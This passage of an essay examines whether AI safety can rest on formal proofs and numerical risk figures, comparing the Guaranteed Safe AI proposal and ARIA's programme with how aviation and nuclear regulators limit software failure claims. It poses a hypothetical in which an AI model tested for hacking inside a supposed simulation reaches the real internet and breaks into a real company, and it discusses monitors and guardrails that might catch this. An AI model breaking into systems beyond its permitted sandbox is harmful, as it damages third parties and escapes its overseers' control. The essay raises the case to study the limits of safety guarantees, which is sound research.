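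Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to both. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, he argued that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. Another participant objected that physicists cannot work out how water freezes from particle laws alone and need experiments to find the right approximations. So knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to make a model of a hospital or a city reliable.

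Omohundro's answer about biology is more convincing. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that a biosafety board has not approved. The proof would then be about the machine, which engineers can model, rather than about human disease, so it would not require a complete theory of biology. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the more general point that a model has to be accurate but need not be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 49. Developers can therefore express uncertainty by making the model less specific. Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "risible" to claim that such models could be both correct and informative enough to be useful. A temperature model clearly can be both, but a model of people's reactions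 to an AI system's advice might rule out all advice if it were broad enough to include every possible reaction.

Dickson also wrote that most advocates expect proofs that effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, answered that the approach requires a quantified limit on failure, which need not be zero. His answer describes the 2024 paper fairly, but a limit of one in a million depends on the world model as much as a limit of zero does.

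Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. But an attacker needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, whereas a safety proof needs one that covers every way the system could do harm. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Stating the assumptions lets others challenge them but doesn't make them true, as with Rushby's advice to state that a hazard list is complete, and a model's builders can state only the assumptions they know they are making.

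A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay compared two properties that engineers might want to prove about a program. They can prove that it will never run two motors in opposite directions. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests, they would need a model of every system it might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. Even writing that specification is hard, although everything involved is software.

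Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. The paper shows that checking the meaning of its own output is NP-complete for a system even in simple forms, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Omohundro replies to similar arguments that developers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't need to verify every possible system. That answers the objection about computing time, but the model would still omit an unknown bug in someone else's database.

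### ARIA's programme turns to cybersecurity

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. It aimed to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains so that it could model the chains mathematically.

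ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI was improving faster than he had expected, so ordinary models would probably soon have the abilities the programme had meant to develop. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems.

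Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By early December 2026, the programme was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code used in millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

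ARIA says it made these changes because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, so they are not evidence that detailed world models failed. They do make the modelling problem smaller, because a proof about software needs a model of its inputs, hardware and attackers, but not of a national power grid. Ammann's plan also acknowledges that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The plan suggests that verification of scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness.

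The current call for proposals from Ammann's team requires applicants to state clearly their assumptions about attackers and surroundings, and a separate team will attack each verified system. An earlier American programme, HACMS, is a good precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by specialists on real systems, including a helicopter. Such attacks can expose a false assumption in a proof, but only if the attackers are free to violate it.

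### A simulation with a real internet connection

Much can depend on one simple assumption about an AI model's surroundings. Suppose testers want to know how well a model can break into computers. They tell it that it is in a simulation, but a setup mistake gives it access to the real internet, and it breaks into a real company's system.

A formal safety guarantee would not prevent this break-in if it relied on the testers' assumption that the AI system could reach only simulated computers. If the world model contained only those computers, a verifier could correctly prove that no action in the model harms a real company, even if the system attacks everything it can reach. The theorem would still be true after the break-in because it is about an isolated network.

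A bad connection is there from the start and affects the whole test, so the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, which assumes a small, fresh chance of error at each step, fits this kind of error poorly. The proportion of tests with a faulty set-up is more useful. If it were 1 in 1,000 and the faults were independent, a single test would have a 99.9% chance of being properly isolated however many steps it took, but 1,000 tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one that was not. Finding a few faulty tests wouldn't establish the proportion without a count of all comparable tests.

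The AI model might find evidence that the company is real but discount it because the testers said otherwise. A monitor that relied on the same model's judgement might make the same mistake, but a separate program could detect the connection before the test began by trying to reach an outside address.

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail might also stop the attack, provided that one of its theories is that the network is real. Suppose that theory has a probability of 1% given the evidence. The chance of harm from an attack, averaged over the theories, would be about 1%, but with α below 0.01 the guardrail would keep the theory and put its upper bound on the chance of harm near 100%. It would also block every attack in a properly isolated test until somebody gave it strong evidence that the network was not connected to anything real.

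## How aviation, nuclear and industrial regulators treat numbers for software failure

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and industrial machinery have approved safety-critical software for decades without an agreed way to measure how likely it is to fail. Many set a numerical target for the whole system, but they disagree about whether a number can also describe the software's likelihood of failure.

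### The aviation target of one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of large aircraft to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that is not expected to happen in the total operational life of all aircraft of one type.

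Rushby shows how this definition leads to the familiar figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10⁷ hours. Suppose also that engineers find ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems, or 100 in all. If p is the probability of each failure per hour, the expected number of catastrophes over the life of the fleet is

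10⁷ × 100 × p.

The expected number of catastrophes equals one when p is 10⁻⁹. The target is therefore a budget derived from fleet size and the number of ways to lose an aircraft. It is also less strict than the definition suggests, because if all 100 failures were independent and exactly at the limit, there would be a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, the expected number would be ten.

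The FAA began to attach probabilities to system failures in 1982, when aircraft were gaining more safety-critical functions. It wanted to ensure that the additional systems would not make a catastrophic accident more likely. The FAA still holds that calculated values should "complement, but not replace, qualitative methods based on engineering and operational judgment".

The FAA requires designers to assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure, and the result must not be catastrophic. It counts a group of failures as a single failure if nobody can show that they are independent. Applying this rule doesn't require a number for faults that two channels share, such as the C that Littlewood and Rushby needed, because the rule doesn't let a design depend on shared failures being rare.

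The FAA also drops the probability requirement where it sees no way to meet it. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because so many things can lead to an evacuation that it considers the probability impossible to determine.

### Aircraft software and its assurance levels

The FAA treats mistakes in software differently from broken parts. It calls a mistake in requirements, design or implementation an "error". Errors can cause failures but "are not considered to be failures". Developers address errors through development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to show "to an adequate level of confidence" that they have found and corrected them. The FAA's definition of development assurance does not include a figure for adequate confidence.

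The ATLAS Consortium reviewed 52 documents on software reliability for the UK's nuclear regulator. It found that the FAA's main concern under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, is traceability. Developers must be able to follow each requirement through the design, the code and the tests. The consortium quotes an observation in an American nuclear report that this approach examines how people developed the software and does not evaluate the risk from the finished product.

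Software gets its assurance level from the severity of the worst failure it could contribute to. Developers must meet the most objectives at Level A and the fewest at Level E. Rushby compared the top three levels in DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, with the probabilities engineers associate with each severity, interpolating the middle probability.

| Level | Worst failure | Associated probability per hour | Objectives |
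|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |

Rushby asked how eight more objectives could reduce the probability of failure a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. The step from Level B to Level A is even harder to explain, because it adds only one objective, a stricter kind of testing called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), yet seems to bring another hundredfold reduction.

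Suppose a program with two channels should shut a reactor down only when both readings are too high, but a programmer has written "or" instead of "and". Level B requires tests in which each decision in the code comes out both true and false. One test with both readings high and another with both low would meet this requirement, and the faulty program passes both. MC/DC also requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. At least one of these tests has only one high reading, and the faulty program then shuts the reactor down when it shouldn't.

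MC/DC therefore catches faults that the weaker tests can miss. But the testers choose inputs to exercise the structure of the code, not to match how often each situation arises in flight, so the results can't provide a failure rate. Rushby's answer was that the objectives make it more likely that the software is perfect. This fits the purpose of the activities but doesn't explain the size of the steps. He allowed a probability of around 10⁻⁴ that a formally verified program is imperfect, which is far above 10⁻⁹.

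The levels are easier to defend as a way to allocate effort than as evidence that software developed to Level A has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. It makes sense to check software more thoroughly if its failure could destroy an aircraft, and this requires no claim about how rarely the software fails.

Designers can also concentrate their effort where assurance is easiest. Rushby notes that guidelines for complex aircraft systems allow a Level A system to consist of a complicated Level C channel and a simple Level A monitor. He believes that his and Littlewood's method, which multiplies the channel's probability of failure by the monitor's probability of imperfection, could justify some of these designs.

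### Claim limits in British nuclear regulation

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts failure probabilities for computer systems but limits how low they can go. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide ONR's inspectors use, a plant should normally claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no lower than about 0.3 for such a system. A lower claim needs a strong justification, and even then 10⁻⁴ is "the best (minimum) that can justifiably be claimed" for any single computer-based safety system. ONR allows that better engineering techniques might one day support a lower figure.

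For systems that run continuously, the limit is 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per year, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. ONR therefore does not accept a claimed rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour for any single computer system, while aviation authorities let Level A software perform functions that have that target failure rate. These positions are compatible because the aviation authorities do not ask what failure rate the software achieves.

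To justify a figure below 0.3, a plant needs two kinds of evidence. The first is "production excellence", which means showing that the developers followed good practice from the first specification to the installed system. They should apply current standards, manage quality and test every function. If an assessment finds weaknesses in this process, the plant has to do further work to compensate for them.

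The second is "independent confidence building", in which a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. The team analyses the code, checks the development process and assesses the tests. It also checks whether the specification is adequate, so it may notice that the shutdown formula ignores broken channels.

If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, ONR takes this as a sign that the production process was poor. As well as correcting the faults, the plant must look for similar errors elsewhere and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This is sensible, because the faults a team finds are evidence about those it missed.

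ONR has no formula for turning the two kinds of evidence into a pfd. It wants the case for software to rest mainly on "deterministic methods", such as analysis of the design and code, with numerical evidence in support. An inspector judges whether the whole case is strong enough for the claimed pfd. Strong evidence of one kind may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound.

The main numerical evidence comes from statistical testing, in which testers choose demands at random with the frequencies expected in the plant. ONR says about 46,000 tests without failure are needed to support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence. A realistic test of this size, with a reliable oracle, would very probably expose the shutdown program's fault.

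### The same evidence, two different numbers

ONR expects 95% to 99% confidence when an inspector decides whether a computer system is acceptable. But engineers who calculate the risk from the whole plant normally use best estimates, which ONR equates with 50% confidence. Supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 tests at 99% confidence but only about 7,000 at 50%. The same 46,000 tests would support a pfd of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 50% confidence, which is lower by a factor of nearly seven.

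The ATLAS Consortium reports that plant risk models often mix cautious figures for software with best estimates for nearly everything else. Software can then appear to dominate the risk simply because its figure is more pessimistic, and a plant might spend money on software when that money would do more good elsewhere. The consortium found a lack of guidance on how to produce best estimates for software, and concluded that no single method could estimate software reliability accurately.

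### The international regulators' common position

ONR is one of 11 regulators and technical organisations, from nine countries, that publish an agreed view on nuclear software. In the latest edition, *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the members of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software agree unanimously that claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system "shall be treated with extreme caution". This is slightly weaker than ONR's limit because it allows exceptions.

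The task force acknowledges that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of a computer-based system, and that estimates usually come from expert judgement. Its chapter on software reliability applies only where somebody has already set a numerical target. The plant must then work out how much its overall risk would change if the figure were different. If the risk hardly changes when the probability of failure on demand rises from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, the plant has little need to defend the exact value.

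The task force forbids reaching a high reliability claim by multiplying together weak claims for several systems, which would largely defeat the limit on each one. Four systems with a pfd of 0.1 each would give 10⁻⁴ if their failures were independent, but they might all fail on the same demand. ONR likewise says that the combined claim for several low-integrity systems in the same accident sequence should be no better than about 0.1.

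The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regards it as an open question, despite much research, whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems, even good ones, are independent enough to justify multiplying their probabilities of failure on demand (pfds). If a plant needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴ to prevent a large release of radioactive material, ONR therefore expects the second system to be simple hardware, as at Sizewell B. It may accept two different computer systems as a special case, after a detailed examination of everything that could make both fail.

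The 10⁻⁴ limit is itself a judgement, and setting it doesn't guarantee that a system meets it. The shutdown program has a pfd of at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, so it would exceed the limit even if every test had missed the fault. The limit can still be useful without being an accurate estimate, because it forces designers who need a lower probability to rely on more than one computer system or on other kinds of protection.

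### How a claim limit changed the UK EPR

The UK EPR, a reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA proposed for Britain, would rely on two computer platforms for protection. The companies claimed a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for Teleperm XS, which ran the main protection system, and 10⁻⁴ for the other platform, SPPA-T2000.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), whose nuclear directorate later became ONR, rejected these figures. Its inspector wrote in the *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* that they would "prove very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The first figure was beyond the normal limit and the second was at it. Together they amounted to a claim of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times lower than the figure for Sizewell B, whose second system was not a computer.

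There were other reasons to doubt that the two platforms would fail independently. The same company had originally developed both, and the design had many connections between systems, some of which let less important systems send commands to more important ones. As far as HSE knew, the developers of SPPA-T2000 had not followed the standards for nuclear protection systems.

EDF and AREVA calculated that using less optimistic figures would raise the plant's estimated risk close to HSE's basic safety levels or above them. The estimate that the plant was safe enough thus depended on figures that the regulator did not believe. HSE raised a formal issue in April 2009 and suggested a hardware backup like the one at Olkiluoto 3, a reactor of the same type in Finland.

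According to ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011), the companies agreed to lower both claims and add a non-computerised safety system.

| System | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised backup | – | 10⁻³ |
| Product, if all fail independently | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The product is the same before and after the change, so it does not show the difference the dispute made. The original design needed two extremely good computer systems that would fail independently. The revised design relies on a more modest claim for each and adds a system that a computer fault is much less likely to disable.

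The revision did not prove that the three systems were independent. When ONR published its report in 2011, it had not seen the detailed design of the backup. It still required EDF and AREVA to justify the figures separately and in combination, along with their figures for parts that several protection systems shared, such as sensors. A fault in shared sensors could defeat all three systems, even if EDF and AREVA claimed less reliability for the computers.

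### The American approach to nuclear software

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives numbers a smaller role. In the 1990s, an industry standard required plants with reliability goals to include software when showing that they met those goals. The NRC's staff declined to endorse numerical goals as "a sole means" of meeting its rules for computers in safety systems. They would judge reliability by "deterministic criteria", requirements that a design must meet however unlikely a failure may seem. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed with this position in October 1995.

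A more recent draft of the same guidance, NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), sets no numerical goal for software. It calls for independence between systems, spare equipment, different means of protection and predictable behaviour. It also requires plants to consider whether a single latent software defect could disable several systems at once. An American reviewer of the UK EPR would therefore have asked what happens if both computer platforms fail, whatever pfd the companies claimed.

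This avoids arguments over figures that nobody can support. But a list of design requirements, like a list of defeaters, doesn't show which of two improvements would reduce the risk more. The NRC does use risk calculations in other decisions. An NRC-published comparison of four industries found that all of them used such calculations to complement deterministic analysis rather than replace it.

The two approaches are closer than they seem. Although the NRC is not a member of the international task force, its staff take part in the meetings, and it has republished the task force's common position with additional appendices. ONR also wants the case for software to be mainly deterministic, but in Britain an inspector must eventually accept or reject a number, which can then enter the plant's risk calculation.

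### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of failure probabilities. Engineers determine the required level from how much the system must reduce the risk. For hardware, they can use component failure rates to calculate whether the system is in the right range. For software, the standard recommends development techniques that become more demanding at higher levels. They include formal methods, modular design and defensive programming (writing code that checks for unexpected values).

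ONR uses these levels but is cautious about the figures. The table compares the standard's range for each level with the pfd ONR initially accepts from a system built with that level's techniques, and with the lowest pfd it will accept after further evidence. ONR has no separate entry for SIL 3, because it expects the most important systems to use SIL 4 techniques.

| Level | Range of pfd in IEC 61508 | ONR's initial figure | ONR's limit |
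|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | – | – |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The initial figure is always at the worst end of the range. To claim 10⁻², a plant might have to apply all the SIL 1 techniques rigorously and add some from SIL 2. A developer who follows the SIL 4 techniques gets credit for only 10⁻⁴, although the SIL 4 range extends to 10⁻⁵.

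This caution reflects a dispute over whether following the techniques shows that software falls within the corresponding range. The argument that it does is that careful methods prevent some faults and expose others, so software developed with more of these methods should fail less often. That is a reason to expect SIL 3 software to be generally better than SIL 2 software, but not to expect a factor of ten between them. Rushby found the same problem with the levels for aircraft software. He also notes that some standards impose objectives with little evidence that they work.

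Development techniques alone can't determine which SIL range a program's pfd falls in, because the pfd also depends on the demands the program receives. The shutdown program's developers could have followed every SIL 4 recommendation, including formal proof, and still have failed to account for broken channels. If three channels are broken on one demand in 5,000, that fault gives a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 range. In a badly maintained plant where three channels are broken on one demand in 50, the same program has a pfd of 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 range.

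A defender could fairly answer that the standard covers much more than programming, including hazard analysis and maintenance, and that people should have found the omission there. This defends the process as a whole, but the range still depends on how well people did the work, which a list of techniques cannot show.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software calls the justification of suitable techniques for each reliability level "a key issue requiring resolution". It still recommends that developers with a numerical target use a scheme of this kind, with levels from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁴. These positions are consistent if the levels serve mainly to decide how much work to put into the software, but not if a certificate for a level counts as proof of the probability.

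American nuclear regulators use SIL certificates without relying on the probabilities. The NRC has endorsed industry guidance that allows a certificate to help show that commercial digital equipment is dependable enough for a nuclear plant. The certificate is evidence of quality, but the plant must still meet the requirements for independence and common faults.

### What the regulators use the numbers for

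A regulator can use a number to set a target, allocate effort, limit a claim or demonstrate that a system is safe. Most of the disagreement is about the last of these uses.

| Regime | Setting targets | Allocating effort | Limiting claims | Demonstrating software safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure | Severity determines the software level | Any single failure must be survivable, whatever its probability | Development activities, with no measured failure rate |
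| UK nuclear | Plant risk levels and a pfd for each system | Safety class determines the techniques | 10⁻⁴ for one computer system | Two kinds of evidence, with statistical tests in support |
| US nuclear | No numerical goal for software | Design requirements for safety systems | Numerical goals are not enough by themselves | Deterministic criteria |
| IEC 61508 | A range of pfd for each level | The level determines the techniques | The ranges stop at 10⁻⁵ | Disputed for software |

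Setting a target or allocating effort requires less evidence than demonstrating that software meets a target. A target is the level of risk people will accept, so it can be reasonable even if nobody knows whether a system meets it. Allocating effort only requires ranking systems by how dangerous they are. A demonstration is a claim about the actual software, and if the claimed probability of failure is too low, people may go without a backup they need.

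Statistical testing comes closest to demonstrating a failure probability numerically, and nuclear regulators accept it for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴. None of the regimes has a procedure for converting a formal proof into a failure probability. They treat a proof as one of the techniques that make a claim more believable.

### Machine learning under the existing rules

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software notes that the nuclear industry is considering artificial intelligence, including machine learning. The task force holds that its common positions "remain applicable" to these technologies. Its caution about claims below 10⁻⁴ would therefore apply to a neural network in a safety system as it does to an ordinary program.

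Some of the other requirements will be harder for neural networks to meet. The task force expects developers to trace software requirements into a design that reviewers can understand. ONR wants independent analysts to examine the source code of the most important systems rigorously. In a neural network, the code that does the arithmetic may be short and correct, but the behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data, so reading the code would reveal very little about when the network fails.

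The NRC's draft calls for behaviour that is both repeatable and predictable. A network that no longer learns can be repeatable, because it gives the same output for the same input. Predictability is harder to achieve. Under the NRC's definition, people must be able to determine the output from known relationships between the state of the system and the required response, and those relationships may be unknown for a large network.

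Statistical testing is easier to apply to a neural network, since testers don't need to understand how the network reaches its answers. It could face the same 46,000 random demands as any other system. But ONR requires every test to start with the system in an identical state, which rules out a network that keeps learning during the tests. ONR also expects the tested configuration to match the one in use, so developers would have to repeat the tests after retraining the network.

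Machine learning could thus make regulators rely more on numbers from testing, because the evidence from design and code review is weaker. In the British system, such a case would have only one strong part, but ONR requires both production excellence and independent confidence building to be sound. Plant designers could instead give the network a task with a modest reliability target and leave shutdown to a simple system that engineers can verify. This would follow the task force's advice to keep reliability claims for complex control systems low and provide the necessary protection elsewhere.

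## Numbers, false assurance and the governance of AI

A number creates false assurance when it makes people more confident than the evidence behind it supports. For example, a regulator may keep asking questions about an AI system whose developer calls it "probably safe", but stop when the developer, with the same evidence, puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a million. Numbers can create false assurance in at least four ways.

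- *Somebody drops a condition.* An analyst writes that the probability of harm is below 1 in a million if the world model is right. The summary for the decision-makers leaves out the "if".
- *Somebody adjusts the inputs to meet a target.* A first calculation gives 3 in a million when the limit is 1 in a million. The analysts re-examine the pessimistic inputs but not the optimistic ones. Each change may be defensible, yet the result drifts towards the limit.
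- *Readers mistake precision for accuracy.* A risk of 1.27 in a million looks better founded than "about 1 in a million", even if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of 100.
- *Readers take a proof of one property as a proof of safety.* A developer proves that an AI agent cannot install unsigned software, and a press release calls the agent provably safe.

The investigation of the Challenger disaster and a review of an American study of reactor accidents describe mistakes like these in enough detail for readers to check them.

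### The space shuttle

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, pointed out that at that rate NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of earlier rockets suggested a much higher risk. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the rate for a mature design slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, so even 1 in 100 per rocket meant a failure about once in 50 flights.

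NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If the officials meant that it ought to be, they had used their target as their estimate.

NASA relaxed its standard for the space shuttle's main engines when the engines didn't meet it. It had originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. When turbine blades cracked, it set the limit for some of them at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Later tests found cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Officials also argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Engineers at NASA's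 Marshall center put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, while the managers they reported to claimed it was 1 in 100,000.

Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel rockets. On earlier flights, gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed these joints, in one case eroding a third of a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

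NASA also had a mathematical model in which the erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat. The exponent came from a line fitted to data on a similar material. Feynman wrote, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Some of the data points were double the fitted value and others were half of it.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite Challenger as a case in which managers relied on numbers while engineers expressed serious concerns in words about the seals in cold weather. Feynman's account makes Challenger a less clear warning against numbers. NASA officials had defended "engineering judgment" as an alternative to "numerical probability usage", and the range safety officer's count would have been a much better guide than their judgement. Feynman's account also doesn't show that the figure of 1 in 100,000 led to the launch. The flight reviews he describes relied heavily on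 the safe return of earlier flights with damaged seals.

### The 1975 reactor study

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and about $4 million. Its analysts drew event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. They put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the executive summary, 100 reactors together had a 1 in a million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, about the same as the chance that a meteor would kill that many in the United States.

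In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five in either direction, was too small.

One of their examples is the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, all fail to work. The chance that a single rod fails was about 10⁻⁴. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three do is 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 affects every rod, it is 10⁻⁶. The analysts had no good model between these extremes, so they multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

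√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Nothing in the data favoured one kind of average over the other. The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They would have preferred an upper and a lower limit, provided the two were close enough together to be useful.

The executive summary made the result look even more certain. It gave the factor of five in notes under the graphs, but no range for its most striking figure, a 1 in 5 billion chance per year that a given person would die in a reactor accident. The comparison with meteors also counted only deaths soon after the accident, so readers who remembered only that comparison could mistake a low risk of early death for a low risk overall. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year would cause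 about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

Some of the analysts' choices raised the estimated risk, so the review doesn't support a simple charge that they adjusted their inputs to make reactors look safe. For example, they added 10% of the probability of each size of radioactive release to the neighbouring sizes. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk instead. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average risk was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If so, the study overstated the danger and still gave false assurance about how precisely it was known. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but that there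 was no way to measure whether they were.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and declared the overall risk estimate unreliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability unless they had adequate data and either stated the uncertainty or used a conservative analysis. Anyone who compared the risk from reactors with other risks had to mention the wide uncertainty.

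Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The United States then had a little over 300 reactor-years of experience with its largest commercial reactors. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time would be about 1.5%. One accident is weak evidence about a rate. But the study had also identified small leaks of coolant and operator errors as major contributors to the risk, and both occurred at Three Mile Island. Lewis and colleagues had complained the year before that the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and rules paid too little attention to these causes. According to an NRC history, the accident revived interest in the study's method. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore useful even though its overall probability was unreliable.

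### When the words are vague

Refusing to give numbers can also be dangerous. In 1961 American military chiefs told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. The White House took the phrase as encouragement, and the invasion failed within days. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who observed that these different interpretations contributed to the failure.

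The CIA analyst Sherman Kent had found the same problem a decade earlier. He and his colleagues had agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", but when he asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

If Kennedy's advisers had said "about 30%" instead of "fair chance", he would have known more clearly what they believed, but their estimate would not necessarily have been better founded, since nobody had a record of similar invasions to count. Readers get false assurance when they treat such a number as a measurement of the world rather than a statement of belief.

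American intelligence agencies now define their probability terms with percentages, so that "likely" means 55% to 80%. This helps with ordinary forecasts, but the lowest band on their scale runs from 1% to 5%. For a catastrophe, "very low" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and a regulator might forbid the first risk but accept the second.

### What the EU code of practice asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, and may express these estimates in numbers, words or both. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a pair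 of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and a percentage range combined with a range of damage in euros.

Companies must also define in advance how much risk they will accept. They usually do this with risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the current model hasn't reached. Companies must also add a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, including the chance that testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities. The code doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm, so two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both comply.

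The code deals better with dropped conditions. A company's report on a model must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. For instance, a company that relied on an isolated test network would have to say that its argument fails if the network is connected to the internet. This is close to requiring a list of defeaters, but the company writes the list and can include only conditions it has thought of.

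### Words and numbers in developers' reports

Developers mostly describe the chance of catastrophe in words. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) called the risk that Claude Opus 4 would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe "very low, but not completely negligible". It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible" in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in another report.

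The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low.

These ratings let Anthropic tell readers that the risk had gone up. They don't show whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or a hundred times the risk. The forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the 186-page August report sets out a formal model for misalignment but treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally.

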